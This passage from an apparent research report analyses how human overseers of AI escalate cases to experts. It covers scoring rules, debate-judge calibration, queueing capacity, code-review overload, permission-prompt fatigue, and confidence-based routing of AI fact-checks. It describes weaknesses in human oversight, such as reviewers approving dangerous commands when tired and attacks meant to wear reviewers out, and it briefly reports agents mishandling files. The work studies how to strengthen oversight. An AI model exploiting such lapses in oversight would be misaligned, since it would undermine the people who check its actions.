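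Participants hardly reacted to the reward rate for "don't know". They chose that answer 46% of the time when the rate was 20%, 47% at 25% and 50% at 33%, and even the largest of these differences could be due to chance. In theory, everyone whose confidence lay between 20% and 33% should have switched to "don't know" as the rate rose. Either few people were in that range or participants paid little attention to the amounts. An organisation that raises the reward for escalation from 80% to 85% of the reward for a correct verdict should not expect novices to raise their confidence threshold by exactly five points.

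The experiment tested whether Democrats and Republicans really believe different facts. With flat pay, their answers differed by 14.5% of the scale on average. The difference fell to 5.8% when participants were paid for correct answers, and to 2.8% when they were also paid for "don't know". Bullock and colleagues conclude that about half of the 5.8% difference came from people who knew that they didn't know the answer.

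Part of the last step, however, comes from how Bullock and colleagues scored "don't know" responses. They gave each one the same position on the scale, whichever party the person supported, so it counted as agreement between the parties. If about 48% of responses show no party difference for this reason and the overall difference is 2.8%, the people who still answered must have differed by about 5.4%, nearly the same as the group that had no "don't know" button. The answers the button removed therefore don't seem to have been much more partisan than the ones that stayed.

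In the journal version, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) conclude that Americans know little about politics but "often recognize their own lack of knowledge". Novices checking an AI's work are in a different position because they can see its answer. As in the earlier cardiology example, someone who knows only that the AI is right 90% of the time would turn down a sure payment worth 85% of the reward for a correct verdict.

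### Penalties in examinations

People can also skip too many questions, as exams that deduct marks for wrong answers show. On a question with five options, a common penalty is a quarter of a mark, so a blind guess scores zero on average. A student who can rule out one wrong option has a one-in-four chance of guessing right and gains 1/16 of a mark on average, so students who know anything about the question do better on average by answering.

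Many students leave such questions blank anyway. Baldiga's 2014 paper *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* describes an experiment with practice questions from American history tests used for university admission. Everybody answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When there was a small penalty and the task was presented as an admission test, women answered fewer questions than men, although they knew as much and were equally confident. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions scored lower than people with the same knowledge who guessed.

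Baldiga (by then publishing as Coffman) and Klinowski later studied a real examination in their 2020 paper *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores*. When Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance examination, a large gender gap in skipped questions shrank. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates.

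Studies disagree on whether penalties generally put women at a disadvantage. Funk and Perrone's 2016 paper *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* reports a trial with over 500 students in the final microeconomics exam at a Spanish university. Each student's exam had some questions with a penalty and some without. Women did better than men on both kinds, and their lead was larger on the questions with a penalty. Risk-averse students had lower scores overall, but the penalty did not seem to hurt them more than other students. The studies differ in subject, stakes and student ability, any of which could explain the conflicting results.

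Equally able overseers can have different thresholds for escalating a case, even under the same payment rule. A novice who escalates twice as often as a colleague may know less, or may only be more reluctant to risk a mistake. The novice's best guesses on the escalated cases can show which explanation is right, as described earlier. The problem is probably worse in examinations than in oversight work, because a student has only one sitting.

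### When showing the payment makes people less truthful

A rule that rewards honesty in theory may fail if people misunderstand it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this by asking undergraduates in Pittsburgh for a probability they already knew. The students learned that there was, for example, an 80% chance that the experimenters had selected a red urn rather than a blue one. They then stated the chance that the urn was red, so any answer other than 80% was a misreport.

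The payment rule was the Brier-type score described earlier, except that the score was a percentage chance of winning $8. A student who said 80% had a 96% chance of the prize if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue, or 84% overall. A student who said 70% had chances of 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Shading the answer towards 50% therefore lowered the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but raised the chance in the worse case by 15 points.

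Students who could see these chances misreported much more often than students who saw no figures, and their errors tended to be towards 50%. According to the 2020 working paper *Belief Elicitation*, more than 40% of reports were wrong when the incentives were transparent, and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. When students had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, their errors no longer tended towards 50%, but many still misreported. Students who learned the figures gradually, through feedback after each round, at first misreported as rarely as the group without figures, but by the end they did so as often as the group with them.

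The same bias in AI oversight would send too many cases to experts. If the threshold for deferring is 85% confidence, a novice who is 90% sure of a yes-or-no verdict but reports 80% would send the case to an expert unnecessarily.

Later work has confirmed the pattern in Danz and colleagues' data but has not shown how widely it applies. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in their *Replication Report*, reanalysed the data and found the same lean towards the centre. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, ran new experiments and got a different result. They had people answer alone and then in pairs, or in the reverse order, and read the pairs' chat messages to see whether anyone planned to misreport.

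When the true chance was 60%, 97% of individuals who saw the payment figures reported it correctly, compared with 92% of those who didn't. For a coin toss, 85% of those who saw the figures reported correctly, compared with 94% of those who didn't. Very few pairs discussed reporting a probability different from the one they believed. Most misreports came on hard questions that required people to combine several pieces of evidence. On the hardest of these, 95% of pairs who saw the figures and all of the pairs who didn't were wrong. No payment rule would have helped them, because they had worked out the wrong probability.

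Healy and Kagel also deliberately tested a bad rule, which gave people the best chance of winning if they claimed to be certain. Someone who believed 60% should therefore have reported 100%, yet 90% of individuals still reported 60%. This fits the weak reaction to prices in Bullock and colleagues' experiment. People often seem to answer honestly by default, whatever the payment rule rewards.

Another experiment by Healy and Kagel, with participants recruited online, suggested that the design of the screen affects the result. Danz and colleagues had used a slider that was hard to set exactly and had not displayed the true probability prominently. Healy and Kagel caution that their study changed too many details to count as a failed replication. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of a study by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that elaborate payment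 rules, despite their theoretical advantages, did not always produce better data than simply asking people what they believe.

Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the payment once, in the instructions, by telling people that answering truthfully earns them the most on average, and keeping the details off the screen where they make their decisions. An organisation that pays AI raters could do the same at no cost. It should still let raters look up the exact rule, since people who work under it for months will want to know how their pay is calculated.

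### Scoring the judges of debates

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) applied a scoring rule to the probabilities that human judges stated. In these experiments, described earlier, judges chose between two answers after hearing either two debaters or a single consultant. The debaters and consultants were people in some sessions and copies of GPT-4 in others.

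A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the session. Without that penalty, a judge who said 50% scored −1 whichever answer was correct, which makes 50% the closest option to "cannot judge". A judge who said 90% scored −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. At 99%, the scores were −0.01 and −6.6. Judges could see their possible scores before they submitted, and they learned the correct answer afterwards. They competed on a leaderboard, but their hourly pay did not depend on the score.

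| Who argued | Judges' accuracy | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| One person | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| One copy of GPT-4 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

Calibration error is the average distance between the judges' stated confidence and their accuracy. In three of the four settings, judges would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping, even though they were right about three-quarters of the time or more. The penalty for long sessions accounts for only about 0.2 of the loss. A judge who was right 78% of the time and always said 78% would have averaged −0.76 before that penalty, while judges of the GPT-4 debates averaged about −1. The difference shows how much a few confident mistakes can lower the average score.

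When two humans debated, judges were too cautious when they were less than 90% sure and too confident above that. When they said they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. An organisation with a threshold of 85% could safely keep those verdicts, but one with a threshold of 95% would keep verdicts it should send to an expert. Feedback and a severe penalty for confident mistakes did not eliminate this overconfidence, although real money might have had more effect than a leaderboard.

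Hearing both sides also helped calibration in other experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judges' Brier score, on which lower is better, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a session with a consultant. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the usual version of this score, so the judges started slightly worse than that and did better only after debates. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used 21 judges, selected for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with each other. Their calibration varied less from person to person in debates than with consultants, which would make it easier to set one threshold for everybody.

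The most recent of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), also tested what would happen if an organisation kept only the confident verdicts. Non-experts read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments, and rated their confidence in their verdicts from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). Of all verdicts given after a debate, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those rated 75 or more. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

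The other 72.4% must have been right about 56% of the time. Sending them to an expert would catch about 82% of all the errors, compared with 72% for the same number of cases picked at random. The judges' confidence was therefore somewhat informative, but acting on it would take a great deal of expert time. Carro and colleagues applied the cut-off after the experiment, and the judges had no option to pass a case on. If the judges had been given that option, they might have chosen better or worse than the cut-off did.

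### The trial nobody seems to have run

None of these experiments paid novices to send an AI's output to an expert, and no published trial seems to have done so. Recchia and colleagues paid some participants for accuracy, but not for escalating. A useful trial would have to separate the effects that Shah and Zhou's experiments combined, which it could do with four groups.

| Group | Can escalate? | Correct verdict kept | Escalated case | Wrong verdict kept |
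|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 20 cents | – | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 20 cents | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 20 cents | 13 cents | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 20 cents | 17 cents | 0 |

Comparing the first two groups would show what the button does without a reward. The third group would show the effect of paying for escalation, and the fourth would show whether novices respond to the amount. The thresholds in the third and fourth groups should be 0.65 and 0.85. The groups could receive different fixed wages to bring their average earnings closer together.

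Each novice would judge 40 real AI answers, about a quarter of them wrong, in a field they had not studied. They would approve or reject each answer before deciding whether to keep that verdict or escalate it, so the researchers would know the novice's own verdict on every escalated case. Experts would judge all of the answers before the novices see them, so that the researchers could count both under-escalation and over-escalation.

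The main outcome should be the average penalty per case, counting a penalty for each wrong final verdict and each use of an expert. A second measure would be the share of their wrong verdicts that novices escalate. If each novice makes about ten errors, and the correlation between escalation decisions on the same novice's errors is 0.1, about 70 novices per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 36% to 46%.

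The trial should last several weeks, with feedback between sessions, because Shah and Zhou's main caveat was that their workers had little time to learn the rule. Half of the novices in each group could see the payments on every screen, and the other half could see them only in the instructions. That would test whether Danz and colleagues' result also holds for escalation.

The last two groups are especially informative because a quarter of the AI's answers are wrong. A novice who knows only that the AI is right 75% of the time should escalate nothing at a threshold of 0.65 and everything at 0.85. One who can tell good answers from bad should escalate some cases in both groups, and the escalated verdicts should be wrong more often than the ones they keep. If both kinds of verdict are wrong equally often, the payment has increased escalation without improving the choice of cases.

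## How does the rate of escalation change how much work gets overseen?

Even a novice who escalates exactly the right cases needs an expert with time to look at them. Suppose an organisation has 20 novices, who each review 15 cases an hour, and eight experts, who each handle 5 escalated cases an hour. Together, the novices review 300 cases an hour, and the experts can handle 40. If novices escalate 10% of their cases, 30 an hour reach the experts, who are busy 75% of the time. At 13%, the experts are busy 97.5% of the time. At 14%, 42 cases reach them each hour, so the backlog grows by 2 cases an hour.

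Waiting times rise steeply before that point. The table assumes that escalated cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average of 12 minutes.

| Share escalated | Experts busy | Spare expert capacity per hour | Average wait for an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 10 cases | 2 minutes |
| 11% | 82.5% | 7 cases | 4 minutes |
| 12% | 90% | 4 cases | 11 minutes |
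| 13% | 97.5% | 1 case | 55 minutes |
| 14% | 100% | none | grows without limit |

Cases arrive at random, so they sometimes come in bursts, and the experts need spare capacity to clear the backlog. If ten extra cases pile up, clearing them takes about an hour at a 10% escalation rate and about ten hours at 13%, by which time another burst has probably arrived. The 55-minute wait is a long-run average that a queue takes many working days to reach, so a team that starts each morning with no backlog would wait less.

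*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) models organisations in which ordinary workers deal with common problems and pass harder ones to specialists. One expert can support 1/(h × q) workers, where q is the escalation rate and h is the expert's time per escalated case divided by the worker's time per case. Here a novice takes 4 minutes per case and an expert takes 12, so h = 3. With q = 0.1, each novice takes up 30% of an expert's time, so one expert can support at most about 3.3 novices, with no time to spare. The example has 2.5 novices per expert, so the experts are busy 75% of the time.

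Training that halves the escalation rate doubles the number of novices an expert can support. Halving the expert's time per case does the same, and a clear note on what the novice couldn't judge is one way to do that. Making novices faster reduces the number an expert can support. If a new tool lets them review 30 cases an hour instead of 15, h rises to 6 and each expert can support only 1.7 novices. The eight experts could then keep up with only 13 novices instead of 20.

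### Counting correct verdicts

Throughput, the number of cases that receive a final verdict per hour, is easy to count but doesn't show the errors caused by escalating too few cases. Suppose that of the 300 cases an hour, 240 are routine, 30 are doubtful and 30 are hard. Novices get 97.5% of the routine cases right, 80% of the doubtful ones and 50% of the hard ones, while experts get 95% right in each group. Novices escalate the hard cases first, then the doubtful ones, then the routine ones.

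| Share escalated | Final verdicts per hour | Correct | Wrong | Added to backlog per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 273.0 | 27.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 300 | 279.8 | 20.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 300 | 286.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| 13% | 300 | 287.9 | 12.1 | 0 |
| 20% | 280 | 272.0 | 8.0 | 20 |
| 30% | 250 | 242.8 | 7.2 | 50 |

A manager who counts only final verdicts sees no difference between the first four rows. But a team that never escalates passes 108 more wrong verdicts in an eight-hour day than one that escalates 10%. Its experts also sit idle, which may look to the manager like a chance to save money.

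Correct verdicts per hour is a better measure, but it is also misleading on its own. At 20% escalation, the team produces one fewer correct verdict an hour than a team that never escalates, but makes less than a third as many mistakes. Its main problem is the backlog, which reaches 160 cases by the end of the day and would take all eight experts four hours to clear. An organisation therefore also needs to track wrong verdicts and waiting cases.

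Raising the escalation rate from 10% to 13% gains only about 1.4 correct verdicts an hour and increases the average wait from 2 minutes to 55. That may be a good trade for training labels, which can wait overnight, but it is a bad one for live approvals, where an AI agent stands idle until someone answers.

All of this depends on novices knowing which cases are hard. If they escalated 10% of their cases at random, the experts would be just as busy, but the team would give only 274.2 correct verdicts an hour, barely more than with no escalation.

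### Lowering the threshold when experts are busy

The deferral threshold of 0.85 in the earlier example assumed a loss of 10 units for each expert review and 100 for each wrong verdict. A queue adds a loss from waiting. Suppose this is 20 units for each hour a case is delayed. A case with 20 others ahead of it waits half an hour, so the loss from escalating it rises from 10 units to 20, and the threshold falls to 0.75. With 40 cases ahead, the threshold falls to 0.65, and with 70 it reaches 0.50, where no yes-or-no case is worth escalating. The true loss is somewhat higher while new cases keep arriving, because each escalation also delays the cases behind it.

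*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this rule. In its model, a language model answers questions and can pass them to experts who are always right but have limited capacity. The best policy counts against each deferral the extra delay it will cause later, so the threshold for deferring depends on the backlog and on how much of the working period is left. In a test with medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts kept up with their work, but greatly reduced avoidable losses when they fell behind. The first judge was a machine, so the test doesn't show whether people could follow the rule.

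People might follow the threshold if the rating form displayed its current value. In the two-tier example, novices who are 80% sure should escalate only while the threshold is above 0.80, which is when fewer than ten cases are waiting. When the queue is shorter than that, they send both hard and doubtful cases, and it grows by about 20 an hour. When it is longer, they send only the hard ones, and it shrinks by about 10 an hour. The queue would hover around ten cases, with a wait of about 15 minutes, and the team would give 288 correct verdicts an hour. A fixed escalation rate of 13% achieves the same accuracy with a 55-minute wait, because novices keep sending doubtful cases when the queue is already long.

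However, a falling threshold can leave mistakes unnoticed. Saketos and colleagues' system learns the right answer only for the questions it defers. If it overestimates accuracy on some type of question, it stops deferring those questions and never receives the answers that would correct the estimate. Similarly, an organisation that learns about its novices' mistakes only from escalated cases will find fewer mistakes in busy weeks, when novices keep more doubtful cases. Reserving a little expert time for random audits, even when the queue is long, would prevent this.

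Many organisations would find a quota simpler. A limit of two escalations per novice per hour caps the total at 40, which the experts can just manage. But hard cases don't arrive evenly. If each novice's 15 cases include 1.5 hard ones on average, some novices will have four in an hour and others none. The limit will then force novices to guess on about 5 of the 30 hard cases an hour, even though the experts have time for all of them. A shared allowance for the whole team avoids most of these guesses.

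The period over which escalations are limited also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), a paper on automatically assigning cases to experts, sets each expert's limit for a batch of cases, such as one day's work, and notes that balancing work over a month is not the same as balancing it daily. A monthly allowance of 6,400 escalations matches the average capacity of eight experts, but 600 could still arrive on one Monday.

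Experts can also take the most serious cases first, which shortens the wait for those cases but not the average wait. At a 13% escalation rate, if a tenth of escalated cases are urgent, they wait about a minute and a half, while the others wait 61 minutes instead of 55. If the escalation rate rises above 13.3%, the least serious cases may never reach an expert, so the organisation has to decide in advance whether to hold them, drop them or accept the novice's tentative verdict. It also needs a strict definition of "urgent", or novices will soon label most escalated cases urgent.

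Batching cases on the same subject saves expert time. If an expert spends 4 of the 12 minutes on each case getting back into the subject, four cases on the same drug would take 36 minutes together instead of 48. That would raise the experts' capacity from 40 cases an hour to 53, and the highest escalation rate they can sustain from 13.3% to almost 18%. Batching suits training labels much better than live approvals, because the first of the four cases must wait for the fourth to arrive.

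### Referrals in a busy hospital

In the two-tier model, novices decide whether to escalate by looking at the case. Medical evidence shows that the escalation rate also depends on how busy everyone is. Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2016), in *Gatekeepers at Work*, analysed 16,355 births over five years in a large British maternity unit. Midwives there look after mothers during labour and refer them to a doctor if the delivery becomes too difficult to manage alone. They earn a fixed salary, so their referral decisions don't affect their pay.

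Freeman and colleagues compared quiet periods (about 0.4 patients per midwife) with very busy ones (about 1.9). Among women whose labour had been induced, which makes it more complex, the share who had a doctor-led delivery rose from 37.1% in quiet periods to 42.3% in very busy ones. Among the other women it fell from 39.6% to 35.8%, mainly because busy midwives arranged fewer epidurals, which make women more likely to need a doctor's help. The two changes cancelled out, so the overall referral rate showed no effect of workload. An organisation that monitors only its total escalation rate could miss a similar shift among its hardest cases.

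Congestion among the specialists had the opposite effect. When the operating theatre was busy with another patient, a mother was about 10 percentage points less likely to have a doctor-led delivery. The study couldn't determine whether this was because midwives called for a doctor less often or because doctors were unavailable, but in either case a patient's chance of seeing a specialist depended on who else needed one at the time.

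Freeman and colleagues interpret the extra referrals at busy times as overtreatment, partly because measures such as the babies' condition at birth did not get worse. But outcomes would also have stayed level if the extra referrals had protected patients whose midwives were stretched. The referrals added about £61 to the cost of the average complex birth. In a staffing calculation, raising the number of midwives on duty from about eight to ten reduced doctor-led deliveries in complex cases by 2.1%. Hiring more first-tier staff can therefore slightly reduce the second tier's workload.

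Overseers of AI may not respond to pressure in the same direction as midwives. When a midwife refers a patient, a doctor takes over much of the work, so referral is a way to cope with a heavy load. Escalating saves a novice overseer time only if it is quicker than giving a verdict. If the form for escalating also asks for a tentative verdict and an explanation, a novice in a hurry will probably escalate less. Midwives also have years of training and watch the patient throughout labour. Their bad decisions often show within hours, whereas many wrong approvals of AI answers do not.

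Trauma services tolerate much more over-triage (sending lightly injured patients to a trauma centre) than under-triage (failing to send badly injured ones), because a missed injury can kill. The same reasoning applies to AI oversight, though the right balance depends on how busy the experts are. In the earlier example, keeping a wrong verdict is 85 units worse than escalating it, and escalating a right one is 15 units worse than keeping it, so up to 5.7 needless escalations are worth accepting for each error sent to an expert. If queues raise the loss from each expert review from 10 units to 30, that figure drops to 1.9.

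Missed escalations are hard to count. Many hospitals have rapid-response teams, which ward staff can call when a patient deteriorates, but a team's records contain only the calls it received. To find cases where staff should have called but didn't, a hospital has to review the notes of patients who later collapsed. An organisation that oversees AI has no event like a collapse to show it where to look, so it would have to review a sample of the cases that novices did not escalate.

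### Backlogs and approval fatigue among people overseeing AI

In the two-tier model, too much escalation produces a visible queue. Overloaded reviewers of AI-written code seem instead to review less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting) at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests involved AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

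The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have approved most of the extra work without comment.

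The company's merge rate stayed flat, and engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects. The reviewers were also professional engineers, who would count as experts in the two-tier model.

Experts who rush can completely hide the fact that they have too many cases. Suppose novices escalate 20% of their cases, and the experts avoid a queue by spending 8 minutes on each instead of 12, which raises their error rate from 5% to 20%. All 300 cases an hour get a final verdict, but only 282 of the verdicts are correct. That is 4.5 fewer than if novices had escalated half as many cases and the experts had spent the full 12 minutes on each. Escalating the doubtful cases no longer helps, because rushed experts are no more accurate on them than novices.

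The pattern is similar in public software projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found no recorded review on 61% of them. Other AI agents were the only reviewers of a further 23%, and people visibly took part in about 16%. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 61% of reviewers described low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers as a problem, including 26% who called them a major problem.

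Live approval has the same structure on a smaller scale. The AI agent is the first tier, and it escalates actions through permission prompts to the user, who may know less about them than the agent does. Users approve nearly all such prompts in Claude Code, but most of the actions are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

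Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts quickly may have been less careful from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake would do them no harm, and Anthropic published the results to support making automatic checks the default in its product. But even the early figure is very low, which suggests that fatigue explains only part of the problem and that many testers weren't reading the prompts even early on.

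Interviews and incident reports support the fatigue explanation. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

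The usual remedy is to ask less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. It also cites work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers out, in which attackers would use a high volume of prompts to do so.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee closer attention, though. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who are closer than professional programmers to the novices in this report. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another first set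 a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

The second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Their rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. Selection explains part of the gap, because people who chose "never" for private data, for example, no longer saw prompts about it. But the gap also appeared for spending money, where 31 of the 35 participants had chosen "ask" and so still saw prompts about it. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

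"Ask" defers a case to the same person, who returns to it later with no more expertise and less time. Unlike escalation to someone who knows more, this delays the decision without improving it.

Time limits can make careful oversight impossible even for experts. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on part of the work, such as borderline marks or the AI's known weaknesses.

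An organisation can check for hidden overload by planting gold questions in the experts' queue as well as the novices', and comparing the share of errors the experts catch on quiet and busy days. If that share falls as the queue grows, the experts' real capacity is lower than the number of cases they close, and the organisation can't sustain as high an escalation rate as that number suggests.

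## Should the overseer or a machine choose which cases reach the expert?

Novices often misjudge which cases are beyond them, so an organisation may prefer to let software choose which ones go to the expert. The software can base this choice on an AI checker's confidence in its own verdict, disagreement between raters, or a trained model's prediction of who will judge a case correctly. Routing by AI confidence has the best evidence, including a large study of non-specialists checking AI outputs. It doesn't require novices to know their own limits, but it misses cases where the AI is confidently wrong, and a novice's doubts might catch some of these.

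### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer. An AI checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro assessed each sentence 50 times, each time splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations and giving a verdict. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

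The human raters came from Prolific and had no special skill at fact-checking. In the first round, 475 people took part. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Using the human verdicts there made about 30 more verdicts correct and raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%. The people here were the second tier, the expert's role in the earlier examples.

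Routing worked for two reasons. First, the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well. The published figures imply that the 280 sentences handed to people, 15% of the total, contained about 47% of the AI's errors. Second, the sentences that were hard for the AI were less hard for people. If human accuracy had fallen as far as the AI's on those sentences, handing them over would have gained nothing.

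The AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, and routing left those errors uncorrected. Even perfect human verdicts on the other 280 would therefore have brought total accuracy to only 93.5%. The 89.3% may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues picked the cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the result. However, a range of cut-offs below 0.74 beat the AI alone.

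### Why assistance stopped helping

In a second round, nine groups of raters received different kinds of AI assistance and a tenth group worked unaided. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, only search results and selected quotations, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. Raters who saw these were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group.

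Showing raters evidence, but not the AI's verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. The gain doesn't justify that loss, because the AI is wrong on about 40% of the sentences routed to people.

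A follow-up collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take a majority vote, and total accuracy reached 91.3%. But people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A later round with the more practised pool makes this explanation more likely.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Routing, first-round raters without assistance | 89.3% |
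| Routing, follow-up raters with evidence | 91.3% |
| Routing, practised raters without assistance | 90.3% |
| Routing, practised raters with evidence | 90.5% |
| Routing, practised raters with the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

On the 280 sentences, practised raters working alone were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than the second-round raters who had evidence. They may have learned to find what the assistant used to find for them. Seeing everything the AI produced, including its confidence, now lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. An organisation that tests an assistant on new raters should therefore test it again a few months later.

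Better AI checkers could also remove the benefit of sending cases to novices. The checker in this study used a model from 2024. If a newer checker were right on 75% of the sentences it was least certain about, first-round raters would make those verdicts worse, and only more skilled people would be worth asking.

### "Can't confidently assess" and the bonus

Raters in the DeepMind study could choose "Can't confidently assess" or skip a sentence, but they were told to try to avoid doing so. Jain and colleagues scored "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong verdict, and choosing it did not bring in an expert. The raters' situation therefore resembled the one in the bottom row of the deferral table in the first section, where a novice should never abstain.

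We also can't tell how accurate raters were when they gave a verdict, because the scoring counts the option as an error and the paper doesn't report how often they chose it. If they chose it in 5% of their ratings, a reported accuracy of 67.3% would mean that 70.8% of their verdicts were right. Raters also stated their confidence on a four-point scale, but the analysis did not use those answers. They could show whether raters tend to be unsure when the AI is confident but wrong.

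Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they made at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. On the 280 sentences, unaided raters were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters shown evidence were right 72.4% of the time with the bonus and 73.3% without it. The bonus improved unaided accuracy on sentences the AI had got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them.

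An all-or-nothing bonus is a weak incentive for many raters. Someone who is right 70% of the time and rates 36 sentences has about an 11% chance of reaching 80%. The scheme also didn't reward an honest "can't assess", so it doesn't test the payment rules described earlier.

### "Trust or Escalate"

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) studied AI judges that predict which of two texts people will prefer. A small model, Mistral-7B, judges first. If its confidence is below a cut-off, the case goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4 is also unsure, the system abstains. These models are long out of date, but researchers still build on the method for setting the cut-offs.

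The confidence measure imitates disagreement between raters. The judge model answers the same question five times, each time given a different set of example preferences, and the system averages its probabilities. When these "simulated annotators" disagree, confidence is low. For GPT-4 on one data set, calibration error was 0.095 with this method and 0.217 with the model's own probability.

To set a cut-off, the organisation needs a sample of cases with human verdicts, usually about 500. It starts with a very strict cut-off, such as 0.999, and lowers it in steps. At each step, the organisation counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases that meet the cut-off, then calculates a cautious upper limit for the true disagreement rate. It stops before that limit exceeds the rate it can tolerate.

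Suppose the organisation wants at least 90% agreement and accepts a 10% risk of missing that target. At one cut-off, the judge accepts 200 cases and disagrees with people on 12, or 6%. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 8.8%, so the cut-off passes. At a lower cut-off, the judge accepts 300 cases and disagrees on 27, or 9%. The upper limit is then about 11.5%, which exceeds the 10% allowed, so the organisation keeps the stricter cut-off.

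With several judges, the organisation sets each cut-off using only the cases that earlier judges passed on, and divides the 10% risk equally among the judges. The whole chain's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The chance that at least one judge misses the target is at most 10%, the sum of their separate risks.

The guarantee covers the average over accepted cases, not any individual verdict, and it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the sample. It is a guarantee of agreement with whoever supplied the human verdicts, not of correctness. If novices label the cardiology questions, the system will reliably reproduce the novices' majority opinion, including their shared mistakes, so experts have to label the sample for specialist subjects.

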